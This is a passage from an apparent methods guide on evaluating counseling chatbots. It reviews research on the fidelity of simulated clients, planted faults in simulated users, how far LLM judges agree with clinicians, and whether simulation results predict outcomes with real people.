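The length score is the smaller of the human and simulated clients' average message lengths as a percentage of the larger. Human clients averaged 18 words per message. The briefest simulated clients averaged 64, which scores about 28 out of 100, and the wordiest averaged 319.

The simulated clients also got better too fast. In each of the first 16 turns, more than 40 percent of the human clients were still stuck in the problem, while the simulated clients started leaving that stage around the third turn. The simulated clients' tone moved from negative to positive at around the same time. At any given turn, 30 to 50 percent of the human clients sounded neutral, but the simulated ones almost never did. In Marta's case, a conversation with no "ok" or "not sure really" should make the developer suspicious.

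The simulated clients again varied too little on the vocabulary measure. Their scores had standard deviations of 7 to 10, compared with 23.8 for the human scores.

Hoang and colleagues tested seven models in two simulator frameworks, the diagram-based Patient-Ψ and Roleplay-doh. Roleplay-doh requires the simulated client to follow written principles drawn from experts' feedback, much as *CARE-Bench* does. The table shows the average of the five scores, where higher means closer to the human conversations.

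| Model playing the client | Patient-Ψ | Roleplay-doh |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8 | 52.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 55.6 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-30B | 59.7 | 47.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 57.3 | 51.7 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 51.3 | 45.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 49.2 | 38.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 46.6 | 33.3 |

The framework and the model affect the score about equally, so a developer should take both choices seriously. Changing either one while keeping the other shifts the score by about 8 points on average. Patient-Ψ scored higher with six of the seven models and practically tied with the other. This makes it clear which framework scores higher, but it doesn't support the researchers' conclusion that the framework matters more than the model.

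The researchers also found that larger models can be less faithful. With Patient-Ψ, the 8-billion-parameter Llama beat the 70-billion-parameter one by 6 points, though the larger Llama did better with Roleplay-doh. In both frameworks, gpt-oss-20b beat gpt-oss-120b. The researchers suspect that more capable models write clients who are too coherent and self-aware.

GPT-based clients tended to match the human conversations less closely, averaging 44 points compared with 56 for Llama-based clients and 54 for Qwen-based ones. Much of this gap comes from the vocabulary measure. The researchers scaled its scores so that the worst of the 14 combinations received zero, which spreads the scores out and gives them a lot of influence on the ranking. Without vocabulary, the gap between the Llama and GPT clients shrinks from 12 points to about 3, and gpt-oss-120b is no longer clearly worse than its smaller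 version. The GPT clients did use a more varied vocabulary than people do, but a developer who mainly cares about the pace of a session has little reason to avoid them on this evidence.

To check the ranking, 20 mental health professionals read pairs of simulated conversations and chose the one that better reflected how a real patient communicates. Their majority choice agreed with *PSI-Bench* about 92 percent of the time. However, the pairs were at least four ranks apart and the professionals saw only the first three client messages, so the agreement shows only that the benchmark can separate clearly better openings from clearly worse ones. The professionals couldn't check how well it measures the way clients change over 16 turns, which matters more for a counseling test.

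### When human raters and a model judge disagree

*PSI-Bench* needs human conversations for comparison, and many developers don't have suitable ones. They usually ask people or a language model to rate the simulated client instead. Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) did both in *PATIENTACT*, and the two sets of ratings led to different conclusions.

Their simulator gives each item in the client's profile a trust threshold. The client's trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4 and rises or falls a little after each exchange. If the counselor asks about something the client isn't ready to share, the client may go quiet, change the subject or push back. The researchers compared this simulator with three earlier ones, Patient-Ψ, AnnaAgent and ConsistentMI. Each of the four simulators played clients in 40 situations involving depression or anxiety, producing 160 conversations of 15 turns each.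 GPT-4o wrote the clients' messages in all of them.

People with a background in psychology rated 80 of the 160 conversations, with three raters per conversation, without knowing which simulator had produced them. GPT-5.4 rated all 160 using the same guidelines. The table shows the highest-rated simulator for each quality and its mean rating out of 5.

| Quality | First according to people | First according to GPT-5.4 |
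|---|---|---|
| Coherence | PatientAct, 4.37 | Patient-Ψ, 4.40 |
| Pace of disclosure | PatientAct, 4.15 | Patient-Ψ, 4.60 |
| Resistance | PatientAct, 3.82 | ConsistentMI, 3.83 |
| Emotional authenticity | PatientAct, 4.15 | PatientAct, 4.17 |
| Realism | PatientAct, 4.15 | PatientAct, 3.85 |

The difference on disclosure is the most worrying. In one situation, the Patient-Ψ client revealed the central problem in her relationship by the fourth turn and was proposing her own solutions by the middle of the session. Human raters gave Patient-Ψ 3.65 for pace overall, but GPT-5.4 gave it the highest rating of the four. A developer who relied on GPT-5.4's ratings could end up with the overly open client that the previous section's disclosure rules are meant to prevent.

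The researchers then removed the part of PatientAct that chooses the client's emotional reaction and behavior before writing a reply. People rated this version lower on all five qualities, with resistance falling from 3.82 to 2.98, but GPT-5.4 rated it higher on all five. If the researchers had relied only on the model's ratings, they would have discarded a component that made their clients more lifelike.

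Sabour and colleagues warn that their judge, GPT-5.4, comes from the same family as the model playing the clients and may favor text close to a GPT model's default style. All four simulators used GPT-4o, so a general preference for the family would have raised their scores equally. A preference for the default style could change the ranking, though, because some simulators constrain GPT-4o more than others. The stripped-down version's result fits this explanation, since that version left GPT-4o freer to write as it usually does. But a judge from any family might give open, articulate clients higher scores, and results from a GPT judge alone can't rule that out.

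*PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes software for running 16 patient simulators under the same conditions. GPT-4o played most of the clients in the demonstration, and the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6, from another model family, as the judge to reduce self-preference. Choosing a judge this way takes almost no extra work and avoids the most obvious case of self-preference, though measuring how strong the preference is requires a separate experiment.

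Their demonstration also paired each client with two therapists, one competent and one instructed to be dismissive and sarcastic. A client that responds to how it is treated should resist the bad therapist more. The judge's ratings of appropriate resistance were higher with the bad therapist for all five simulators, although for two of them the difference was less than 0.1 on a five-point scale. One simulator let clients leave, and its sessions with the bad therapist averaged 5.1 of the 15 possible turns.

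*PatientHub* uses a judge from a different model family but still treats its realism ratings as illustrative only, because earlier studies found that model judges sometimes reverse experts' rankings. This caution is justified, since changing the family removes only one possible source of bias. Checking whether the new judge agrees with people requires human ratings of the same conversations. Human ratings also have limits, as the people rating PatientAct's clients agreed with one another only moderately.

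### Whether the checks would notice a faulty client

A fidelity score is useful only if it falls when the simulated client behaves less like a human one. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested this by deliberately breaking simulated users. These users did work tasks rather than therapy, asking AI agents to make things such as web apps, games and design files. They were based on sessions in which people had done the same.

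For each session, the researchers extracted a profile of the person and had a model replay that person's part with a new agent. They then repeated the replay with one fault added to the simulated user's setup. If $s(x_i^C)$ is a metric's score for the normal replay of session *i* and $s(x_i^p)$ is its score for the faulty one, the average drop over *n* sessions is

$$\bar{d}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[s(x_i^C)-s(x_i^p)\right]$$

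The metric detects the fault if the whole 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is above zero. For measures that describe a group of users, the researchers applied a similar rule to repeated samples of 100 sessions. The table lists each of the ten faults with its counterpart in a counseling test.

| Fault in the work tasks | Counterpart in a counseling test |
|---|---|
| Favors one agent | The client is warmer to one counselor model, whatever it writes |
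| Carries over dissatisfaction with the original agent | A client built from a bad session distrusts every counselor |
| Approves broken work | The client agrees that a useless exercise helped |
| Stops early | The client leaves halfway through |
| States all requirements at the start | The client discloses everything at once |
| Pursues a different goal | Marta talks about a problem she doesn't have |
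| Drops the user's constraints | Marta is suddenly willing to confront the head teacher |
| Changes writing style | Marta writes long, polished paragraphs |
| Helps the agent debug its work | The client analyzes her own thinking like a therapist |
| Switches language | The client switches language |

Zhou and colleagues tried four existing suites of metrics on these faults. They used a generous rule, counting a fault as detected if any one of a suite's metrics fell. SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six faults, VISTA detected five and Sim2Real detected none. Some metrics rose when they should have fallen. When the simulated users approved broken work, VISTA's best metric gave the faulty groups higher scores than the normal ones in almost every comparison. An agreeable user never contradicts anything, so it can easily score well on a consistency check.

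None of the four detected favoritism. The simulated user that favored one agent kept the same goal, requirements and style, but excused that agent's errors and gave it warmer feedback. Each conversation could therefore look normal by itself. The favoritism shows up when the agents are compared, which is the purpose of the test.

The researchers' own suite detected all ten faults. It combines three kinds of measure:

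1. **Ranking of agents.** A judge labels how the user reacts to each piece of work. Acceptances and normal endings count in the agent's favor, while corrections and rejections count against it. The suite ranks the agents on this basis and compares the result with a reference ranking from another source.
2. **Behavior of the whole group.** The suite compares simulated users with real ones on what they ask for, how they write, how much of the information they supply, and whether their feedback becomes more negative after an agent makes an error.
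3. **Faithfulness to the individual.** A judge checks whether the simulated user keeps the original person's goal, requirements, style and standards for accepting work.

Only the ranking measure detected favoritism, and the effect was small. Agreement with the reference ranking fell by 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1. Detection also depended on how common the fault was. The researchers measured it with the AUROC, which is 1 when a score separates faulty groups from normal ones perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance. The AUROC was 0.99 when all the replays eligible for replacement came from the favoring user, but only 0.55 when a tenth did. A client that is slightly biased, or biased only in some sessions, would probably pass this suite too.

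The perfect score also deserves some skepticism, since the same team chose the faults and designed the suite that detects them. Two errors can also hide each other. The normal simulated users wrote more messages than real people, so a fault that made them stop early brought them closer to the human average and raised their scores for group behavior. Another part of the suite had to detect that fault.

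Counseling is harder to check than the work tasks for two reasons. In the work tasks, the researchers could open the files to see whether the agent had delivered what the user approved, but no file shows whether Marta's session helped her. The ranking measure also needs a trustworthy reference ranking. The researchers got theirs from real users' reactions to the same agents, but most developers of counseling chatbots have no comparable data.

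### Planting faults in your own client

The general method still carries over. A developer who has a fidelity check can break Marta on purpose and see whether the check notices:

1. Run all 50 profiles with the normal client and save the transcripts.
2. Add one fault to the client's instructions and change nothing else. Run the same profiles again with the same counselor models.
3. Apply the usual checks to both sets, without telling the judge or the human raters which is which.
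4. Calculate the drop in score for each profile, then the average drop and its confidence interval.

Suppose the check is a rating from 1 to 5 for how naturally the client discloses information. The rating averages 3.8 for the normal clients and 3.1 for the faulty ones, and the 50 individual drops have a standard deviation of 1.5. The average drop is 0.7, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.7 ± 1.96 × 1.5/√50, or about 0.3 to 1.1. Because the interval excludes zero, the check has detected the fault. If the average had risen, the check would be giving clients higher ratings for having the fault, which is worse than failing to detect it.

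The developer can make Marta too agreeable by telling her to accept every suggestion and say it helps. The rating for resistance should fall, and *PSI-Bench*'s measures of stage and tone should move further from the human pattern. A judge that scores only coherence may well miss the change. PatientHub's bad therapist can also expose the problem, because the agreeable Marta will thank a counselor who has just insulted her.

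The developer can make the simulated client disclose everything right away by switching off the release rules, putting the whole profile in the prompt and telling the client to share it in the first two messages. Checking single replies against the profile will probably find nothing wrong, since every fact is correct. The record of what the client revealed at each turn should show the problem immediately. If the judge's rating for pace doesn't also fall, the developer shouldn't use that judge to assess pace.

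Favoritism can only appear when Marta, the simulated client, talks to at least two counselor models. If the developer tells her to be warmer to counselor B, excuse its mistakes and say that she feels better after talking to it, B's lead over A will probably grow, while the ratings of her realism may hardly change. To detect the favoritism, human raters can mark each counselor message as helpful or unhelpful without knowing which model wrote it. The developer then compares how Marta responds to equally helpful messages from the two counselors. If she responds warmly to 40 percent of A's and 65 percent of B's, something other than the quality of the messages is affecting her responses.

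Once a check detects a fault planted in all 50 sessions, the developer should plant it in only 25, and then in five. A fault that appears in every session is easy to notice, and accidental faults are likely to be rarer.

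## Scoring the sessions

The developer can score Marta's session by having the simulated client fill in a questionnaire, or by having a separate judge or clinicians rate the transcript. The questionnaire covers whether the session helped and what the counselor was like to talk to. Raters use a scale such as the CTRS to assess whether the counselor did what a competent therapist does. Clinicians can check the judge's ratings by scoring the same transcript on the same scale, but neither set of ratings shows whether anyone felt better.

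### When the simulated client fills in the questionnaire

A person who fills in the PANAS adds information that isn't in the transcript. A human Marta might write "yeah, that helps" during the session and then rate "ashamed" 4 out of 5. The simulated Marta has no feelings to report, so the model answering for her predicts what someone like her would put. Any other model with her profile and the transcript could do the same.

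Wang and colleagues proposed replacing hired actors with language models. In their 2024 method, ClientCAST, the simulated client completed five questionnaires after each session, all of which psychologists use with human clients. The WAI-SR and HAQ-II cover the relationship with the therapist, and the SEQ covers how the session felt. The other two were the SRS and CECS. The answers produced scores for the session's outcome, the relationship and the client's feelings. The prompt contained the transcript, which a judge would also get, and part of the client's profile (their problem, reason for coming and personality traits).

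Wang and colleagues tested reliability in two ways, using the 300 human sessions labeled high or low quality. For the first test, a model extracted a client profile from each session, including symptoms and traits. The model then played that client in a new session, with the original transcript as a guide to how the person talked. They extracted a second profile from the new session and compared it with the first using the F1 score, which is 1 when both profiles have exactly the same labels.

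Across four models, F1 ranged from 0.69 to 0.90 for symptoms and from 0.57 to 0.78 for traits. The traits should have been easier, since each had only three to five levels, while there were 61 possible symptoms. Resistance to the therapist was among the least consistent traits. This also affects the questionnaires, because the prompt may describe a resistant client who never resists in the transcript.

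In the second test, the completed questionnaires distinguished high-quality sessions from low-quality ones. That is encouraging, but sessions with two competent chatbots probably differ much less than a good and a bad human session do. The four models, which included GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku, are also long obsolete, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

### Three points of view from one model

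*Ψ-ARENA* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) had eight chatbots each counsel 100 simulated clients for 25 rounds, and scored each session from three points of view to get a fuller picture. The client's scale covers trust and satisfaction, the supervisor's covers professional technique and ethics, and the counselor's is a self-assessment. GPT-4o played the clients and filled in all three scales, so Claude's "self-assessment", for example, was GPT-4o's rating of Claude.

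With a counseling prompt, the chatbots passed the client scale in 43 to 72 percent of sessions, the supervisor scale in 14 to 47 percent and the counselor scale in 22 to 77 percent. Zhu and colleagues conclude that supervisors are stricter than clients, but the average scores suggest another explanation. The table shows these scores for two of the chatbots, with pass rates in brackets.

| Scale | Range for each item | Average needed to pass | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
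|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | 0–4 | Above 2.63 | 2.75 (72%) | 2.69 (64%) |
| Supervisor | 0–4 | Above 3.00 | 2.87 (47%) | 2.80 (30%) |
| Counselor | 0–5 | Above 3.89 | 4.08 (77%) | 3.78 (42%) |

The simulated supervisor gave all eight chatbots higher average scores than the simulated client did, but fewer sessions passed on the supervisor scale because its pass mark is higher. The averages aren't strictly comparable either, because the two scales measure different things, so these results don't show that one rater is more demanding than the other.

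A more basic problem is that the overall pass rates don't fit the scoring rule. A session is supposed to pass overall only if it passes all three scales, so the overall rate can't be higher than the lowest of the three scale rates. But Claude's overall rate is 84 percent, and its rate on the supervisor scale is only 47 percent. The overall rates aren't usable until someone explains the discrepancy.

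Two graduate students with a background in psychology also ranked 30 dialogues from four of the chatbots. Their rankings broadly matched GPT-4o's, most closely on the client scale. They ranked the dialogues rather than scoring them because their absolute scores had fluctuated too much in a pilot, so their rankings can't show whether the pass marks are set at the right level.

### VERA-MH: comparing a judge with clinicians

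VERA-MH, the test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, has the fullest clinician validation of its judge, though the first attempt went badly. In *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025), 15 licensed clinicians rated an early set of conversations. The judge gave the top rating, "Best Practice," 88 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the clinicians. The clinicians rated the chatbot's behavior "Actively Damaging" 7 percent of the time, but the judge never did. Two clinicians rating the same conversation gave different ratings 57 percent of the time, so the clinicians weren't a dependable standard either.

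The developers revised the rubric and the judge, trained the clinicians more thoroughly, and gave the judge and the clinicians the same form, with 30 items about specific behaviors. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, then tested the new version on 90 conversations. Three models played users from ten profiles, and each model talked to GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Three of six clinicians rated each conversation independently, without knowing which chatbot was in it.

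Each conversation received a rating on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot confirmed the risk and whether it guided the user to human care. The possible ratings were "Best Practice," "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm," "High Potential for Harm" and "Not Relevant." Bentley and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha=1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the disagreement they observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement they would expect by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

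| Comparison | Alpha |
|---|---|
| Clinicians with one another | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the clinicians' consensus | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o with the clinicians' consensus | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.2 with the clinicians' consensus | 0.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with the clinicians' consensus | 0.77 |
| The four judges with one another | 0.78 |
| The same judge over five runs | 0.92 to 0.98 |

This is a large improvement, and it suggests that a judge with a detailed form can do about as well as one more clinician. When Bentley and colleagues added GPT-4o to the group as another individual rater, alpha was 0.76, almost the same as the 0.77 for the clinicians alone. GPT-4o's higher score of 0.81 against the clinicians' consensus doesn't make it better than a clinician, because a consensus of three people is less erratic than any one of them and so is easier to agree with.

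The judges still missed some of the most serious failures. They caught between 77 percent (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 85 percent (GPT-5.2) of the ratings where the clinicians' consensus was "High Potential for Harm." Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed the most harm even though it had the highest overall agreement. A tester who mainly wants to catch dangerous replies should choose a judge by the share of these ratings it catches instead of by alpha.

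GPT-4o was no longer lenient overall, as it was harsher than the clinicians' consensus as often as it was milder. But this varied by dimension. It tended to be too harsh about guiding users to human care and too mild about confirming risk, so it could rate a chatbot that never asked about suicidal thoughts too leniently. Its agreement with the consensus also varied by chatbot, from 0.92 for GPT-4o's conversations to 0.71 for Gemini's. A judge's preference for its own family could contribute to that gap, but the clinicians also agreed with one another most about GPT-4o's conversations, which may have been easier to rate.

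Bentley and colleagues also checked whether the clinicians could recognize the user each profile was meant to produce. The clinicians' ratings matched the intended level of suicide risk 71.6 percent of the time, and in most of the mismatches the clinician saw less risk than the profile specified. For disclosure, which could be low, moderate or high, their ratings matched only 36.5 percent of the time, when guessing would get about a third right.

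The disclosure result is a serious problem for anyone who reports scores by type of user. A chatbot may appear to handle secretive users well when the users weren't secretive. The developer should label each session by what the client actually disclosed. For Marta, this information is in the record of released items.

All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company that develops VERA-MH, and were trained in its rubric. Their agreement shows that people and models can apply the rubric consistently, but clinicians elsewhere might want a different one.

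### Why a stable judge can still be wrong

Developers often run a judge several times and take similar scores as a sign that it is reliable. Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment*, tested whether a judge that scores consistently also agrees with experts. They used 18 counseling sessions in Japanese, generated in April 2024. Claude 3 Opus played six clients with problems at work, and each client met three counselors. One was GPT-4-turbo with a minimal prompt. The other two, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both had a structured prompt that required, among other things, two reflections before every question.

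Fifteen counseling experts rated the sessions, eight to ten per session. In the summer of 2026, four judges (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5) each scored every session three times. Experts and judges used the same five scales, each from 1 to 5. Four came from motivational interviewing: cultivating change talk, softening sustain talk, partnership and empathy. The fifth was an overall rating, shown below.

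| Rater | GPT-4-turbo, minimal prompt | GPT-4-turbo, structured prompt | Claude 3 Opus, structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 2.39 | 3.22 | 3.25 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.61 | 4.14 | 4.69 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.72 | 4.92 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.03 | 3.97 | 4.36 |
| Fable 5 | 4.44 | 3.97 | 4.53 |

All four judges scored the sessions too high, by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average. Errors in ranking are more serious, because a constant excess would not affect comparisons between chatbots. The experts clearly preferred GPT-4-turbo with the structured prompt to GPT-4-turbo with the minimal one, but GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 scored the minimal version about half a point higher, so a developer using either judge would have rejected the better prompt.

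Repeating the judge can't fix this. Suppose the score of session *i* in run *r* is

$$s_{ir}=q_i+b_i+e_{ir}$$

where $q_i$ is the quality experts would see, $b_i$ is the judge's consistent error about that session, and $e_{ir}$ is the random variation between runs. Averaging more runs shrinks $e_{ir}$ and leaves $b_i$ exactly as it was. In their written reasons, the judges often rewarded respectful wording, orderly structure and quick movement toward a plan. The experts complained about directive counseling and shallow reflection of feelings. A judge that values the wrong things will value them again on the next run.

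Kiuchi and colleagues measured stability with the intraclass correlation for a single run, which ranged from 0.33 to 0.96 depending on the judge and the scale. This correlation can be low even for a consistent judge if it gives nearly every session the same high score, because the scores then vary so little between sessions. Gemini gave the Claude sessions an overall score of 5 in all 18 ratings, so its scores were perfectly repeatable but couldn't distinguish one session from another.

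The judges did much better on partnership, meaning how far the counselor treats the client as an equal. All four ranked the three counselors in the same order as the experts did, and the correlations between runs were 0.90 to 0.95. A specific question seems to make judges less likely to reward general polish. On this evidence, a tester should not rely on a single overall rating.

The experts' ratings are an imperfect standard too. For a single expert, the intraclass correlation was between 0.20 and 0.26 on four of the scales and only 0.03 for softening sustain talk. The simulated clients probably contributed to that last figure, because they were so compliant that they produced little sustain talk for the counselor to soften. The experts rated the clients' naturalness at 4.65 out of 10.

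### Whether judges reward avoiding the problem

If judges reward smooth sessions, a counselor may score well by never raising anything difficult. *When Clients Stop Following* tested this with 19 counselor models, including GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-v3.2, Gemini-3.1 and MiniMax-M2.5. Each counseled cooperative clients and 30 resistant clients played by CARS, a simulator whose clients resist when the counselor seems to confirm their negative beliefs. DeepSeek-v3.2 was one of the counselors, and it also played the clients and judged the sessions.

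The four general-purpose models scored well above the existing specialized counseling models on most scales. All four unexpectedly received higher CTRS scores with resistant clients than with cooperative ones, by 0.4 to 1.2 points. The researchers attribute this to avoidance. When clients resisted, these models shifted toward explaining psychology and asking about thoughts and feelings, and they seldom confronted the resistance. The judge apparently scored the resulting calm as good counseling.

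This account is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the researchers suggest. Asking a resistant client about their feelings can be good counseling, especially in motivational interviewing. Clients also resisted GPT-5.4 in 26 percent of turns and the researchers' own model, STREAMS-RL, in 23 percent. These similar rates give little support to the researchers' claim that GPT-5.4 avoids resistance while STREAMS-RL engages with it.

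They also proposed a measure that doesn't need a judge. It asks how closely the counselor's reply depends on what the client has just said, and gives more weight to surprising client messages:

$$I=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{pmi}(p_t;c_{t+1})}{\sum_t w_t},\qquad w_t=-\log_2 p(p_t)$$

Here $p_t$ is the client's message and $c_{t+1}$ is the reply. Their pointwise mutual information (pmi) is high when the reply is much more likely after that message than in general. With resistant clients, GPT-5.4 scored 1.15, the highest of all 19 models, and STREAMS-RL scored 0.79. The researchers interpret a high score as skill at defusing resistance for one model and as genuine responsiveness for the other, so pmi can't show which model counsels better.

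Human ratings could have shown whether the judge overrates avoidance, but the four licensed CBT practitioners rated only six of the models, none of them general-purpose. The researchers say the practitioners contradicted the judge, but the practitioners gave their highest ratings to STREAMS-RG, which also had the judge's highest CTRS score of the six. STREAMS-RG uses GPT-5.4 to write its replies, while a small trained model chooses the strategy. To answer the question, practitioners would have to rate GPT-5.4 on its own, without knowing which model they were reading.

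### When clinicians do the scoring

Clinicians can score the sessions directly if there are few enough. *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* (Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues, 2026) used this method for 48 sessions in German. Behavioral activation treats depression by helping people plan activities that may improve their mood. GPT-4o ran the chatbot and also played the users, whose profiles came from clinical training cases. Ten clinical experts (two licensed psychotherapists and eight advanced trainees) rated the sessions on the Q-BAS, which has 14 items, each scored from 0 to 6, with 3 considered satisfactory.

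The chatbot averaged 4.03 and was satisfactory on 13 of the items. The individual item scores were more useful to the developers than the average. The chatbot was best at assessing mood (5.42) and worst at explaining how rewards reinforce an activity (2.92). The experts also noted a problem that a checklist could easily miss, which was that the chatbot accepted whatever activity the user proposed, including an evening nap, without asking whether it was a good idea for that person.

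The simulated users were easier for the chatbot to handle than they should have been. On scales from 0 to 6, the experts rated the users' authenticity at 2.75 and their difficulty at 1.23. In the two sessions with consistently low ratings, one user kept asking for general self-help advice and the other kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered each question and lost control of the session. Those two sessions probably show its weaknesses better than the other 46 do.

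The safety rating needs even more caution. It averaged 5.90 out of 6, but the chatbot's crisis instructions were never tested, because no user disclosed suicidal thoughts, even though some of the profiles included them. VERA-MH handles this better, because its judge can answer "Not Relevant" when no risk comes up, and those conversations don't count toward the chatbot's ratings.

Expert scores can be imprecise too. Only one expert rated each session for the main results. When another licensed therapist re-rated 18 of the sessions, the intraclass correlation was 0.55, with a confidence interval from 0.15 to 0.80. One expert's rating is enough to find faults in a chatbot but not to rank two similar chatbots.

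### What to fix before scoring

A tester who chooses the scoring rules after seeing the scores can, even unintentionally, choose rules that favor a preferred chatbot. The developer of Marta's counselor should therefore write down five decisions before the first session.

The rating scale should suit the therapy, have items on specific behaviors and allow the answer "not applicable." The developer should state any pass mark as an average per item, so that readers can compare it across scales. The developer should also name the main result in advance, such as the mean of the six CTRS items, and report each item separately.

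The scale then needs anchors, which are descriptions of what earns each score. For guided discovery in Marta's session, they might be:

| Score | What the counselor does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Tells Marta what to think |
| 2 | Offers other explanations for the panel's decision and asks if she agrees |
| 4 | Asks questions that lead her to another explanation |
| 6 | Helps her find another explanation and compare it with the evidence |

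With these anchors, a judge has a reason to give a low score to a warm counselor who does Marta's thinking for her. For safety, yes-or-no questions may work better. In the current version of VERA-MH, described by Belli and colleagues, the judge answers up to 35 questions, most of them yes-or-no. The judge checks for the most serious failures first in each dimension and moves on to the next dimension after finding one, so the developer can see which behavior lowered the rating.

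Blinding means hiding from the raters which chatbot they are reading. The developer should remove model names from the transcripts, including any the chatbot gives itself. Kiuchi and colleagues labeled their counselors Moon, Star and Sun, but kept the same labels for every client. An expert who disliked Moon with the first client could expect to dislike it with the next, so new labels for each client are safer. People who wrote the client profiles shouldn't rate how realistic the clients are. Bentley and colleagues excluded one clinician's ratings of the simulated users for this reason.

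Order matters because raters get tired and change their standards. In the VERA-MH validation, each clinician rated 10 to 20 conversations with one chatbot at a time. The clinicians agreed consistently, but if they had all become stricter, the chatbots they rated later would have looked worse. Mixing the chatbots and giving each rater a different random order prevents this. A model judge should score each transcript in a fresh conversation, so that earlier transcripts can't influence it. If it compares two transcripts, it should see them in both orders.

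The last decision is how many ratings to collect. If a single rating has reliability *r*, the average of *k* similar ratings has reliability

$$R_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With *r* = 0.25, about what Kiuchi and colleagues found for one expert on most scales, the formula gives a reliability of 0.75 for the average of nine experts. With the 0.55 from the behavioral activation study, it gives 0.79 for the average of three. For repeated runs of one judge, the formula shows only how repeatable the average is, because every run shares the judge's consistent errors.

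The judges in the VERA-MH validation gave nearly the same ratings each time they scored a session, so rerunning them would have added little. A second session with the same client can go quite differently, but neither Kiuchi and colleagues nor Kuhlmeier and colleagues repeated their sessions. If a pilot shows that the judge is stable, the developer should spend the rest of the budget on new sessions rather than on rerunning the judge.

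## Whether results with simulated clients predict results with people

Predictive validity is how well scores with simulated clients predict results with people, which can mean three different things. Suppose again that the developer's chatbot scores 4.1 and the rival scores 3.9.

- **The average is right.** With human clients, the chatbot would also score about 4.1.
- **The ranking is right.** The chatbot would beat the rival with people too, whatever the two scores were.
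- **The same cases go wrong.** The people the chatbot fails are like the simulated clients it failed, and it fails them for the same reasons.

Any of these can be true without the others. If a chatbot fails 10 of 50 simulated clients and 10 of 50 people, the simulated failure rate matches the real one. But if the simulated clients it failed were guarded and the people it failed agreed with everything, a developer relying on the simulation will fix the wrong problem.

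The largest comparisons between simulated users and people come from medical advice and customer service, where researchers can check whether a conversation reached the right result.

### Medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK written scenarios describing symptoms. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Doctors had agreed on the answers in advance. Three randomly assigned groups each consulted one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would use at home, mostly a search engine.

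The researchers then replaced the participants with GPT-4o, which they told to play a patient with no medical knowledge. They ran each of the ten scenarios ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

| Task | Chatbot given the scenario directly | Simulated patients using a chatbot | People using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right level of care | 56.3% | 57.3% | Under 44.2% |
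| Naming a relevant condition | 94.9% | 60.7% | Under 34.5% |

The simulation overestimated people's accuracy by at least 13 percentage points at choosing care and 26 at naming conditions. People who used a chatbot were no better than the control group at choosing care, and they were worse at naming conditions.

The transcripts help explain the gap. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in roughly 66 to 73 percent of conversations with people, but people included one in their answers only about half as often. The person's first message also left out important information in 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely. A simulated patient has the whole scenario in its prompt and is unlikely to overlook half of a reply. In counseling, a real client might similarly agree with a good suggestion and never think about it again.

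The simulated patients also varied far too little. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

To test whether the simulation at least identified the difficult scenarios, Bean and colleagues fitted a line for each chatbot:

$$h_i=a+b\,s_i+e_i$$

Here $h_i$ is people's accuracy on scenario *i*, $s_i$ is the simulated patients' accuracy, $a$ is a constant and $e_i$ is the difference between people's accuracy and the line's prediction. The slope $b$ is how much human accuracy rises, on average, for each point that simulated accuracy rises. A slope of 0 means simulated accuracy does not help predict human accuracy.

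For the level of care, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. A slope of 0.33 means that people do 33 percentage points better on a scenario that every simulated patient gets right than on one that every simulated patient gets wrong. The uncertainty was large (±0.25, ±0.31 and ±0.38), so only GPT-4o's slope is clearly above zero. For naming conditions, there was effectively no relationship, with slopes between −0.17 and −0.01.

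A low slope doesn't necessarily mean that the simulation puts the scenarios in the wrong order. The slope equals the correlation *r* multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads:

$$b=r\,\frac{\sigma_h}{\sigma_s}$$

Because the simulated results were nearly all 0 or 100 percent, their standard deviation $\sigma_s$ must have been close to 50 points. If human accuracy had a standard deviation of 20 points, even a perfect correlation would give a slope of only 0.4. The slopes for level of care may therefore be low partly because the simulation exaggerated the differences between scenarios. Exaggeration can't explain the near-zero slopes for naming conditions, where the simulation failed to predict which scenarios people would find hard.

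### Customer service

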